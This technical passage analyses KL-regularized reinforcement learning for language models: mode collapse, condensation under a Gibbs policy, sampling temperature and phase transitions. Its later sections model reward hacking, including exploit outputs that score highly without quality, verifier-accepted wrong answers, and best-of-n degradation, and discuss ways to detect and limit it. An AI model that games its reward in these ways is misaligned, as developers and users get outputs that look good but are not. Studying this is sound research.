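GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward of 1 for producing either "1" or "2" in the right format and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary KL-regularized training, with various coefficients and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which was more likely under the original model. With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often.

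This result doesn't fit the equilibrium explanation very well. The two answers tie, so a run that produces only 1s has reached the optimum only if the original model almost never chose 2 among its valid answers. A run that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum.

Their second test used a reward model with continuous scores, where condensation is more plausible. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and counted functionally distinct responses. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each sample with the others for the same prompt. The two MARA rows use the penalties KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p).

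| Model | Reward used in training | Score from another reward model | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, KL(p ‖ q) | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, KL(q ‖ p) | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

Ordinary training left the number of distinct responses almost unchanged. A measure based on the meaning of the responses fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 under both ordinary methods, and MARA did not restore it. Neither measure shows a policy close to being concentrated on a few outputs.

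MARA also helped a chemical language model find high-scoring molecules, though the gains were modest. In the harder of two tasks, at the stricter threshold, the number of unique molecules found rose from 1,098 to 1,235.

MARA would work badly on long text if training fully reached its target distribution. Acceptable outputs that the reference model rarely writes usually far outnumber the acceptable ones it typically writes. If a checker tests only the final answer, giving all accepted outputs equal probability would put most of the weight on odd or meaningless text that happens to end correctly. The method seems to work partly because training stops long before it reaches that distribution.

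### Tied answers can drift apart during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that does not involve temperature. They analyse gradient ascent on expected reward alone, for a policy with one adjustable number (a logit) per outcome. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

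p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's current mean reward. An outcome's probability multiplies its own update, so common outcomes gain faster than equally good rare ones.

Suppose answers A and B both pass, with initial probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent, and a failing answer has the remaining 50 per cent. The Gibbs policy would keep the odds of A against B at 1.5 at every temperature. Under the equation above, the odds rise to about 4.8 by the time the failure rate falls to 1 per cent, and to about 38 when it reaches 0.01 per cent. The drift slows as failures disappear, because both answers' advantages over the mean shrink.

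A KL penalty opposes this drift, but only weakly if T is small. With reference odds of 1.5, dropping B completely adds 0.51 nats of KL divergence, which at T = 0.001 is a penalty of 0.0005 units of reward. Random variation in the samples can easily outweigh this penalty. This would explain the runs that produced only 1s or only 2s.

Sinha and colleagues overstate two points. For two outcomes whose rewards differ by Δ, their theorem gives a rate of 2Δp(1 − p) for the log-odds, so once the better outcome dominates, its odds grow only linearly with training time. Their abstract instead describes odds that diverge exponentially, at a rate set by the reward difference. A KL penalty also replaces each reward r with r − T ln(p/q), and the log-odds stop changing once they reach the Gibbs values, although the paper says the result holds regardless of KL regularization.

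The rate in the abstract is correct for a different update rule, the natural policy gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the distribution. Without a penalty, this rule turns the reference model into q(y) exp(r(y)t)/Z after training time t, which is exactly a Gibbs policy with temperature 1/t. So an unfinished run can look like a finished one at a higher temperature, which may be why Song and Zhu's undertrained models still followed the formula.

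In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. After training using GRPO with an entropy bonus, nearly all samples ended at the first destination. If the bonus applied to the entropy of whole paths, all 42 paths would be equally likely at the optimum, and only 83 per cent of samples would end there. The training dynamics must have caused the rest of the concentration.

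One proposed method divides each outcome's reward by its frequency among the current samples. The policy then converges to probabilities proportional to reward, so outcomes with equal reward become equally likely. The method was tested by training Gemma-3 4B on three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, using a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty towards the original model.

| Task | Valid answers found, GRPO | Valid answers found, rescaled rewards |
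|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

These results show that GRPO missed many valid answers that the same model could learn to produce. They don't include the model's outputs before training, so some of the missing answers may already have been rare.

The chemistry results are harder to interpret. On a task both groups call ALL-AMIDE, the standard method failed to find 100 good molecules in 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues' comparison, but needed only about 1,400 evaluations in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments. The apparent benefit of either remedy therefore depends heavily on how well the baseline was set up.

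### A model may be unable to represent the target

Dymetman gives another reason pass/fail training might leave a model producing very few outputs. A model that writes token by token can easily memorize one correct answer, because it only has to make each successive token nearly certain. But to match the filtered model, which is the low-temperature limit for pass/fail rewards, it has to get the probabilities right at every branching point. If it can't, a narrow policy that always passes may score better than a diverse one that sometimes fails.

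When this happens depends on T. At T = 0.001, a fixed answer with a surprisal of 139 nats incurs a penalty of 0.14, so it beats a diverse policy close to the reference model only if that policy fails more than about 14 per cent of the time. At T = 0.0001, the threshold falls to about 1.4 per cent.

Dymetman illustrates the argument with sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 sequences. The policy chooses the last token knowing only the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model, which has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. Gradient ascent on the exact KL-regularized objective gave these results:

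| T | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The restriction explains only part of this collapse. To pass every time, the policy must follow each middle token with one particular last token, and the first token must match that last token. The policy can therefore use at most three sequences, one for each middle token. A policy that produces 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions always passes and has a smaller KL divergence than one that always produces 000. It therefore has a higher objective at every positive temperature, so the final narrowing from three sequences to one is a failure of optimization.

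A control experiment supports this reading. Dymetman trained a policy conditioned on both earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered model exactly. It still collapsed at low temperature when training began from the reference model, but starting from a policy already trained at a moderate temperature greatly reduced the collapse. The result therefore depended on where training started, whereas the Gibbs policy depends only on the reward, the reference model and T.

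### Refreshed references and missing samples

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refreshes the reference model during training, as Song and Zhu do. Refreshing it lowers the effective temperature. If a policy condensed after ten completed rounds, plotting the results against the stated coefficient would put the transition at ten times its true temperature.

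Refreshing the reference model can also make accidental losses permanent. In theory, answers with equal reward keep their original odds through any number of rounds. But if one of them becomes rare by drift, the next reference model also assigns it a low probability, and the penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards the original odds.

Finite sampling causes a separate problem because training can't directly reward an output it never draws. Suppose a run draws 320 answers to a prompt, and the probability of the best answer stays at 0.1 per cent throughout. The run then has a 73 per cent chance of never drawing that answer, while it reinforces whichever good answers it does draw. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse of GRPO to this kind of early reinforcement, which it traces to minimizing KL(p ‖ g), where g is the Gibbs policy. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently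 flexible model would match the target by minimizing the divergence in either direction, so the direction matters only if the model isn't flexible enough or training doesn't reach the minimum.

Song and Zhu's main experiment largely avoided this problem because it drew 2,048 answers from each starting point during training and had at most seven options to cover. In a frozen system, the few outputs that dominate the distribution would be far too rare in the reference model to appear in any sample of feasible size.

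### What happens to entropy in larger runs

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Average token entropy usually fell quickly, and models with lower entropy gave less varied responses. How far entropy fell depended on details that do not appear in the Gibbs formula.

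One of these was clipping, which ignores updates to a token once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction since sampling, by default 20 per cent in either direction. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent prevented the collapse and increased entropy, because rare tokens in successful answers could gain more probability. Raising the lower limit to 28 per cent made the collapse worse. More updates per batch of samples sped up whichever change was already under way. Less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy.

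At a fixed positive T, a reward function and a reference model determine a single Gibbs policy, so runs that differ only in clipping but end with different entropies can't all have reached it. Song and Zhu cite a clearer case from Park and colleagues, who found that clipping can reduce entropy when rewards are random. If the rewards carry no information about the outputs, the Gibbs policy is the reference model, so training should not change the entropy.

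The gain in accuracy did not require the fall in entropy either. When Jin and colleagues used an adaptive entropy bonus to keep entropy near its original level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose and ended higher than without the bonus.

Another common finding is hard to reconcile with the Gibbs policy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training with pass/fail rewards often improves accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The Gibbs policy raises the pass rate μ on every prompt that the reference model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so it also raises the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − μ)^k. If this chance falls, the pass rate has dropped on some prompts, and the model is not at the Gibbs optimum for them. These may be prompts it never saw in training.

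### How to tell condensation from other kinds of collapse

The first check is whether training has reached the optimum. Taking logarithms in the Gibbs formula gives

ln p(y) − ln q(y) = r(y)/T − ln Z

For a sample of outputs, a plot of the left side against reward should therefore be a straight line with slope 1/T. Both probabilities are easy to compute for any output, and the plot does not require Z. A different slope would mean a different effective temperature, as in Song and Zhu's experiment, and scatter around the line would mean that the policy is not a Gibbs policy at any temperature. Under a pass/fail reward, all accepted outputs should have the same log-ratio, so differences among them would be easy to see.

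Measuring the policy's entropy at several temperatures would test the prediction, provided the reference model is fixed and each run continues until the policy stops changing. If the distribution condenses, entropy should fall to near zero at a positive temperature T_c, which the random energy model formula estimates from the spread of the rewards and the reference model's entropy. Each temperature needs two runs, one starting from the reference model and one from a narrower policy. If they end with different policies, at least one has not reached the optimum.

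Comparing the KL divergence with the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the reference model can't by itself identify the cause of a collapse, because the two are nearly equal in any collapsed policy. With a pass/fail reward, however, the optimal policy's KL divergence has an upper limit, which is 4.6 nats if the reference model passes once in 100 attempts. A policy that always gives the same answer, with a surprisal of 139 nats, has a KL divergence of 139 nats, so it can't be optimal.

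Repeated runs can show what determines which outputs dominate. One set would keep the reward function fixed and change only the random seed for training. Another would use reward models trained on the same preference data from different seeds.

| Cause | New training seed, same reward | New reward-model seed | Longer training at the same coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | Same winners | Usually different winners, if the scores differ by about T_c or more | No change |
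| Large reward gap | Same winners | Same winners | No change |
| Drift among tied outputs | Winners can differ | Winners can differ | Can keep narrowing |
| Good outputs never drawn | Winners can differ | Winners can differ | New winners can appear |
| Refreshed reference model | Same winners, if each round reaches its optimum | Usually different winners, once frozen | Keeps narrowing |

For long text, these comparisons should use groups of outputs that share a plan.

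A small version of the experiment would need little compute. The experimenter could ask a model for a three-digit number and give each of the 1,000 numbers a fixed random score from a Gaussian distribution. If the reference model chose the numbers about equally often, T_c would be 0.27 standard deviations of the score. The experimenter could sample the model enough to draw every number many times, and could compute the exact Gibbs policy for each of a few dozen sets of scores. Comparing the trained model with the exact policy would show how well training had reproduced it. A separate comparison of the exact policy with the REM's predictions would test whether the REM describes a system of this size.

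## Is lowering a model's sampling temperature the same as lowering the KL penalty?

Lowering the sampling temperature is not the same as lowering the KL penalty. Users choose the sampling temperature when they generate text, and it acts on one token at a time, whereas the KL coefficient acts on whole outputs through their rewards. The two can favour different outputs, so a sudden change in a model's text at some sampling temperature does not show that a KL-regularized policy would condense.

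A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and samples the next token with probability proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is the sampling temperature. This is the same as raising each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the model uses its original probabilities, and as τ approaches zero, the chance that it picks the most probable token approaches 1.

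A Boltzmann distribution over whole outputs has only one normalizing constant. At temperature τ, each output y has a probability proportional to p(y)^(1/τ), where p(y) is its probability at τ = 1.

### Two ways to cool the same model

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations can follow A, but only one can follow B.

| τ | Probability of A, cooling each token | Probability of A, cooling whole outputs |
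|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.5% |

Token-level cooling acts on the first token's probabilities, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so it favours A. Whole-output cooling acts on the probabilities of complete outputs, which are 0.06 for each of the ten that begin with A and 0.4 for the one that begins with B. At τ = 0.5, the squared probabilities of the ten A outputs add up to 0.036, against 0.16 for the B output. Near zero temperature, token-level cooling leaves the ten A outputs, all equally likely, while whole-output cooling leaves only the B output.

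*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the general formula. Under whole-output cooling, the next token v has a probability proportional to

p(v)^(1/τ) · Σ p(continuation after v)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over every way of finishing the text. In the example at τ = 0.5, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Token-level cooling leaves this sum out, so the two methods agree only if the sum is the same for every possible next token. This holds when a model chooses each token of a fixed-length output independently. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the belief that the methods always agree as a common misconception. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) calls the effect of rescaling at every step "local normalization distortion".

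For τ below 1, the logarithm of the continuation factor is −(1/τ − 1) times the Rényi entropy of the continuations, a variant of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to probable outcomes. Whole-output cooling therefore penalizes uncertainty about the rest of the text, and longer continuations usually have more of it. If this entropy is 0.1 nats per token at τ = 0.25, 100 extra tokens divide the continuation factor by e^30.

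In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to match the whole-output distribution at τ = 0.25. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to very short answers. The instruction-tuned version kept a reasonable length and scored 78.4 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.4 per cent under token-level cooling. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 41.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent under token-level cooling. For a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, the differences were two points or less.

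Sampling from the whole-output distribution without training is difficult because its normalizing constant is a sum over every possible text. One method extends many partial texts in parallel, weights them, and periodically resamples them by weight. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial texts at τ = 0.25. Within 64 tokens of each resampling, a few large weights dominated, as in a frozen pool of samples, and the effective number of texts fell to about 8. The final 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

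### Surprisal in place of reward

Whole-output cooling gives a true Boltzmann distribution, but its energy is surprisal. Talwar and colleagues show that it is also the Gibbs policy for one particular reward, a multiple of the output's log-probability under the reference model. If the reward is exactly ln q(y), the Gibbs policy is proportional to q(y)^(1 + 1/T), so a KL coefficient of T has the same effect as cooling whole outputs to

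τ = T/(1 + T)

With this reward, lowering T from infinity to zero lowers τ from 1 to 0. With a reward for correctness or helpfulness, lowering T can favour outputs that have low probability under the reference model. Lowering the reference model's sampling temperature would suppress those outputs.

Cooling a model that KL-regularized training has already brought to its optimum is different again. Raising the Gibbs policy to the power 1/τ gives

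q(y)^(1/τ) · exp(r(y)/(τT))

Lowering the sampling temperature gives the same reward term as a KL coefficient of τT, but it also sharpens the reference model's probabilities. The result equals the Gibbs policy at τT only if the reference model gives the same probability to every output it can produce.

Lowering the KL coefficient can change the ranking of outputs by probability, but cooling whole outputs never does. In the three-output example from the start, answer B is 3.3 times as probable as the slightly better answer C at T = 0.1. Suppose each answer is a single token, so that cooling each token is the same as cooling whole outputs. Sampling at τ = 0.1 then makes B about 158,000 times as probable as C. Dividing the KL coefficient by ten instead gives C more than 99.9 per cent of the probability.

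### Abrupt changes in generated text

Several groups have looked for phase transitions by varying the sampling temperature. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) measured how easily an ideal classifier could tell whether a text was sampled just above or just below a given temperature. For one prompt and ten-token continuations from Pythia 70M, a small language model, this measure peaked near τ = 0.02 and τ = 0.5. The locations of the peaks varied strongly between prompts.

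Arnold and colleagues describe the change at τ = 0.5 as a crossover rather than a true phase transition. Systems with a limited number of energy levels often have a similar peak in their heat capacity, and so did a basic model that sampled words independently by their overall frequency. The change at τ = 0.02 could have an equally simple cause. If the logits of the two most likely tokens differ by 0.05, the odds favoring the top token rise from 2.7 at τ = 0.05 to 148 at τ = 0.01.

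They also found that the mean surprisal, measured with the model's original probabilities, sometimes rose as the temperature fell. This cannot happen in a Boltzmann distribution whose energy is surprisal. In the A and B example, token-level cooling raises the mean surprisal from 2.05 nats at τ = 1 to 2.23 at τ = 0.5 because it shifts probability toward the branch whose individual outputs are less probable.

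Later studies used much longer texts. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, generated 1,024 tokens at a time with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. They based energy on the inner products of token vectors rather than on surprisal or reward. For every size, the energy curve changed slope near τ = 1.2, where the text turned into nonsense. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, found that texts from two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, stopped repeating themselves periodically at about τ = 0.8. This value is approximate because the temperatures tested were 0.3 apart, with ten texts at each.

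Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) give the strongest evidence for a true transition in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. They labelled each word generated by Pythia 160M with its part of speech and measured how far correlations between the labels extended. At τ = 0.4, the correlation between proper nouns levelled off at a positive value as the distance between them grew. At τ = 1 it fell as a power of distance, and at τ = 1.6 it fell faster. The sum of the correlations grew in proportion to text length below about τ = 1 but levelled off above it. Physicists look for this dependence on length in a phase transition, and a smooth crossover would not produce it. The effect was absent at the start of training and appeared after about 100 steps.

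This transition between repetitive and incoherent text is different from condensation. A text that repeats one sentence forever has strong correlations between distant words, but another sample may repeat a different sentence. Nakaishi and colleagues found that the number of distinct repetition frequencies grew with text length in the low-temperature phase, so the samples did not all fall into the same few loops. None of these studies reports the participation ratio of whole outputs, which would test for condensation directly.

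*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) tests whether power-law correlations require a special temperature. Kühn and Rosenow built artificial languages in which a top symbol produces two or three others, each of those produces more, and so on down to the visible tokens. The exact next-token probabilities are known, so training errors cannot affect the results. In their main test, with 16 symbols and texts of 1,024 tokens, the dependence between tokens fell as a power of the distance between them at every temperature they tried. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, and they found no critical point.

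The tree structure explains the power law. In a simplified version with two symbols, the correlation falls by a constant factor with each step along the tree. Two tokens that are r tokens apart in the text are only about 2 log₂ r steps apart on the tree, so exponential decay along the tree becomes a power law in the text. A power law at τ = 1 is therefore weak evidence that a language model is near a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow note that their result does not rule out a transition in trained models, and it does not explain why Nakaishi and colleagues saw correlations level off at low temperature.

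### Random grammars that freeze

One model of language does contain the random energy model. Eric De Giuli introduced this model, the Random Language Model, in 2019 and worked out its low-temperature behaviour in 2026. It generates text from a random grammar with N hidden symbols, which act as categories such as "noun phrase". Some rules replace one hidden symbol with two hidden symbols, and others turn hidden symbols into visible ones. Each rule of the first kind has a weight exp(X), where X is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/(2ε). The parameter ε is the grammar temperature, and when it is low, the weights are very unequal.

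A given hidden symbol has N² possible pairs of successors. As De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, points out, the sum of their weights is the partition function of a random energy model. In the notation used here, it has M = N² states, a reward spread of s = 1/√(2ε) and a temperature of 1. Its critical temperature is

T_c = s/√(2 ln M) = 1/√(8x), with x = ε ln N

The temperature stays at 1, so the choice of rule freezes when T_c rises above 1, which happens when x falls below 1/8. This calculation covers a single choice, but a corpus uses the same rules repeatedly. De Giuli treats that case with an approximation that averages only over weights a typical grammar would contain. The approximation avoids the error of averaging Z over extremely rare sets of rewards and gives the same threshold.

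*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) identifies two earlier changes as x falls. Below x = 1, symbols with the same parent become correlated, and below x = ½, some symbols become more common than others. Each change occurs where the central limit theorem fails for a sum of weights. This happens at twice that sum's critical temperature, so neither change is condensation.

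The use of rules condenses at x = 1/8. Above this value, the entropy per symbol grows in proportion to ln N, while below it the entropy stays bounded as N increases. The number of likely texts can still grow exponentially with length when the entropy per symbol is bounded, so the grammar does not keep producing the same few texts. New rules also continue to appear. In simulations, the number of distinct rules grew roughly as the square root of corpus length near the threshold, and as the 0.15th power of length at x = 0.004. Doubling the corpus adds about 41 per cent more rules in the first case and 11 per cent in the second.

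Giorlandino and colleagues suggest that natural languages lie near the threshold, because the number of distinct words in a text also grows roughly as the square root of its length. But the model predicts about the same exponent for x between 1/8 and 1/2, so this growth rate alone does not show that languages lie near the threshold.

Convergence to the sharp transition is slow because the behaviour depends on ln N. Raising N from 10 to 80 multiplies the number of possible rules by 512 but less than doubles ln N. With N = 40, each symbol has 1,600 possible pairs of successors, and the earlier estimate of the random energy model's transition width implies a gradual change between about x = 0.2 and x = 0.125. Reducing the width to 1 per cent of the critical temperature would take about e^2500 hidden symbols. This slow convergence explains why earlier simulations left it unclear whether the model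 had a true transition. Kühn and Rosenow's main grammar allows only 16 rules per symbol, far too few for rule use to freeze sharply.

A grammar temperature of τ raises every rule weight to the power 1/τ. This multiplies each X by 1/τ, which has the same effect as multiplying ε by τ². A grammar with x = ½ would therefore reach the freezing threshold of x = 1/8 at τ = ½. De Giuli considers one version of the model that normalizes the weights over all ways of filling in a tree, and another that normalizes them separately for each parent symbol. Both showed the same scaling in simulations, so the choice between global and step-by-step normalization seems to matter much less here than in the A and B example. But in both versions, the temperature acts on the choice of hidden rules. A language model's sampling temperature acts on visible tokens, so the grammar's threshold does not predict a sampling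 temperature at which a language model would freeze.

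## Are the outputs that survive condensation bad ones?

Condensation does not by itself make outputs bad. If errors in the proxy reward are Gaussian and independent of true value, the few outputs that dominate after condensation are far better than average. Outputs become bad when the highest scores come mostly from errors, which can happen while the policy still uses a vast number of outputs.

Descriptions of reward optimization often treat concentration on a few outputs and reward hacking, in which outputs score highly without being good, as one problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without a KL penalty, a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) argues that repeated updates under an imperfect reward concentrate the policy and make it more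 prone to reward hacking. A small extension of the random energy model separates the two effects.

### Winners with independent errors

Write each proxy reward as r = v + e, where v is the true value and e is the error. Suppose both are Gaussian with mean zero, independent of each other, and that the reference model is uniform over M outputs. The Gibbs weight then splits into two factors:

exp(r/T) = exp(v/T) · exp(e/T)

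Above T_c, the error factor averages out and doesn't affect the distribution of true values. If σ_v is the standard deviation of the true value, its mean under the policy is

σ_v²/T

which is what a perfect reward would give at the same temperature. The error does its damage by widening the spread of the proxy to s = √(σ_v² + σ_e²), which raises the critical temperature. Below T_c the weight stays on the highest proxy scores, and to leading order the mean true value stops rising at σ_v²/T_c.

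With a million outputs and both standard deviations equal to 1, T_c is 0.27, compared with 0.19 for a perfect reward. The surviving outputs have a proxy reward of about 7.4. Their true value averages half of that, 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. These are leading-order figures, and the finite-size correction lowers the highest proxy reward to about 6.9 and the average true value of the output that attains it to about 3.4.

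Only about 300 of the million outputs have a true value above 3.4, so the winners are very good, although the best available output has a true value of about 4.9. The other half of a winner's score is luck. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's value.

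Cooling a frozen policy further gains almost nothing. At half the critical temperature, two draws match half the time on average. At zero temperature they always match, but the mean true value is only about 0.05 higher. The best scores differ by about T_c, or 0.27, while the true values of those outputs differ by much more, so the ranking at the top is mostly noise. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the correlation between proxy and true value among outputs that score above a threshold m. In this example it is about √2/m, or 0.2 near the top. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the true value still rises with the threshold even as the correlation falls toward zero.

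The lost diversity matters if someone has a better way to judge outputs than the proxy. At twice the critical temperature, the mean true value is only 1.9, but the policy still samples from thousands of outputs, whose true values have a standard deviation of about 1. A person who could recognize true value and chose the best of 100 draws would get a true value above 4 on average. Well below the critical temperature, 100 draws would mostly repeat one or two outputs with true values of about 3.4.

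### A switch to exploits without freezing

Now suppose that one output in 10,000 is an exploit, meaning that its score has nothing to do with its quality. Ordinary outputs have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Exploits score lower on average, with a mean of −1, but have a standard deviation of 2. Relative to the reference model, the total weights of the two populations are

ordinary outputs: exp(1/(2T²))

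exploits: 10⁻⁴ · exp(2/T² − 1/T)

They are equal when 1.5/T² − 1/T = ln 10,000, which gives T ≈ 0.35. In the table, the true value of an ordinary output equals its reward, every exploit has a true value of −1, and the reference model has 200 nats of entropy, as in the earlier examples.

| T | Share of exploits | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
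| 0.4 | 9% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.35 | 54% | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 12.2 | −0.9 |

As the temperature drops, the true value peaks near T = 0.42 and then falls below the reference model's average, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Neither population is frozen at these temperatures, since the exploits alone would freeze at T = 0.10 and the ordinary outputs at 0.05. At T = 0.3 the policy still uses about e^168 different exploits, so a sudden loss of quality is not evidence of condensation. The KL divergence does show the switch from ordinary outputs to exploits, since at the temperature where the switch happens it is about 4 nats for the ordinary outputs and 25 nats for the exploits.

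The exploits remain unfrozen at the switch only if there are enough of them. At T = 0.35, the logarithm of their number must exceed 2/T², or about 16, which means roughly ten million exploits. With only a million, they would freeze among themselves at T = 0.38, while ordinary outputs still held most of the weight. Slightly below 0.35, the policy would then move from a broad range of ordinary outputs to a few exploits, losing quality and diversity together, as the usual warnings describe.

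A general rule covers both models. Differentiating the mean true value under the Gibbs policy with respect to 1/T gives

the covariance of v and r under the policy

Lowering the temperature therefore helps as long as higher-scoring outputs tend to be better among those the policy currently produces. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for soft best-of-n, where the best temperature is the one at which the covariance between score and quality is zero. A developer could estimate this covariance by having careful human judges grade a sample of the policy's outputs. The covariance under the reference model is a poor substitute, because exploits make up only 0.01 per cent of that model's outputs.

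Pass/fail rewards behave differently. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the checker accepts (hacks), and rejected ones. Correct responses and hacks earn the same reward, so the Gibbs policy keeps the reference odds between them, and both gain share as T falls. Yet *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that training can raise the acceptance rate while lowering correctness. The exact optimum can't do this at any temperature, so the drop in correctness must come from the path that training takes, as does the drift between tied answers.

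### Competing tails in best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling can reach exploits too, by drawing more samples. It succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers in the pool beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. Yano and colleagues use this to predict how accuracy changes with n. Going from one sample to two helps if a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one. For very large n, the answers with the heavier upper tail win. If both kinds of answer have Gaussian scores with different spreads, there are four phases:

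| Mean score of correct answers | Spread of correct answers' scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Larger | Rises |
| Higher | Smaller | Rises, then falls |
| Lower | Larger | Falls, then rises |
| Lower | Smaller | Falls |

Yano and colleagues call the second row reward hacking. They estimate that incorrect answers catch up at

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)]

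This formula doesn't account for how common each kind of answer is. In the exploit example it gives n* = 1.6, but the estimate rises to about 1.5 million when we include the fact that only one output in 10,000 is an exploit. Yano and colleagues report that this correction barely changed accuracy on their data, presumably because neither kind of answer was usually that rare.

They tested the theory on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each, scored by six reward models. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. In 71 per cent of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and the smaller spread of scores, which is the condition for reward hacking. Accuracy over all problems still rose with n. With the smallest reward model, it rose from 32.6 per cent at n = 32 to 37.3 per cent at n = 8,192, but on the problems where hacking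 occurred, it fell from 15.8 to 3.7 per cent.

The overall spread is a poor guide to the upper tail, which may explain much of this gap. On grade-school mathematics problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed downwards under all six reward models. Much of their extra variance therefore came from answers with very low scores, which are never selected. In some cases n* may also have exceeded 8,192. For one set of problems and the smallest reward model, a Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45 per cent of the correct-answer distributions but only 23 per cent of the incorrect-answer ones.

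Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require the correct answers. It fits two Gaussians to the scores seen so far and stops sampling once the number of samples exceeds the estimated n*. With the smallest reward model and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule raised accuracy on the hacking subset from 3.7 to 7.9 per cent and used 28 per cent fewer samples, without changing overall accuracy.

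Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which the true value falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They tested several ways to avoid crossing it, using small proxy reward models trained on preferences with 25 per cent label noise. When hacking appeared, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature reached the peak true value without the later decline. Tuning the temperature requires some outputs with known true values.

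They state as a theorem that the average true value under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases, provided true value is bounded and non-negative. Those conditions are not enough. Let u be an output's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and let its true value be u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰/2. The average true value under best-of-n rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 near n = 55, and then climbs towards 0.5. A search that stops at the first decline can therefore miss a later improvement. A single peak is guaranteed only under further conditions, such as true value rising and then falling with the percentile.

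Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can degrade past a critical number of samples even when the reward model has a small average error on the reference model's outputs. They observed the rise and fall on grade-school mathematics problems. Their alternative method replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean size of the error under a policy p is at most

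(root-mean-square error under the reference model) · √(1 + chi-squared divergence)

however the errors depend on true value. The same penalty also discourages condensation. Always giving an answer with a surprisal of 139 nats has a KL divergence of 139 but a chi-squared divergence of about e^139, so no usable coefficient would allow it. The drawback is that such a policy also has difficulty reaching rare outputs that really are excellent.

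### Heavy-tailed errors

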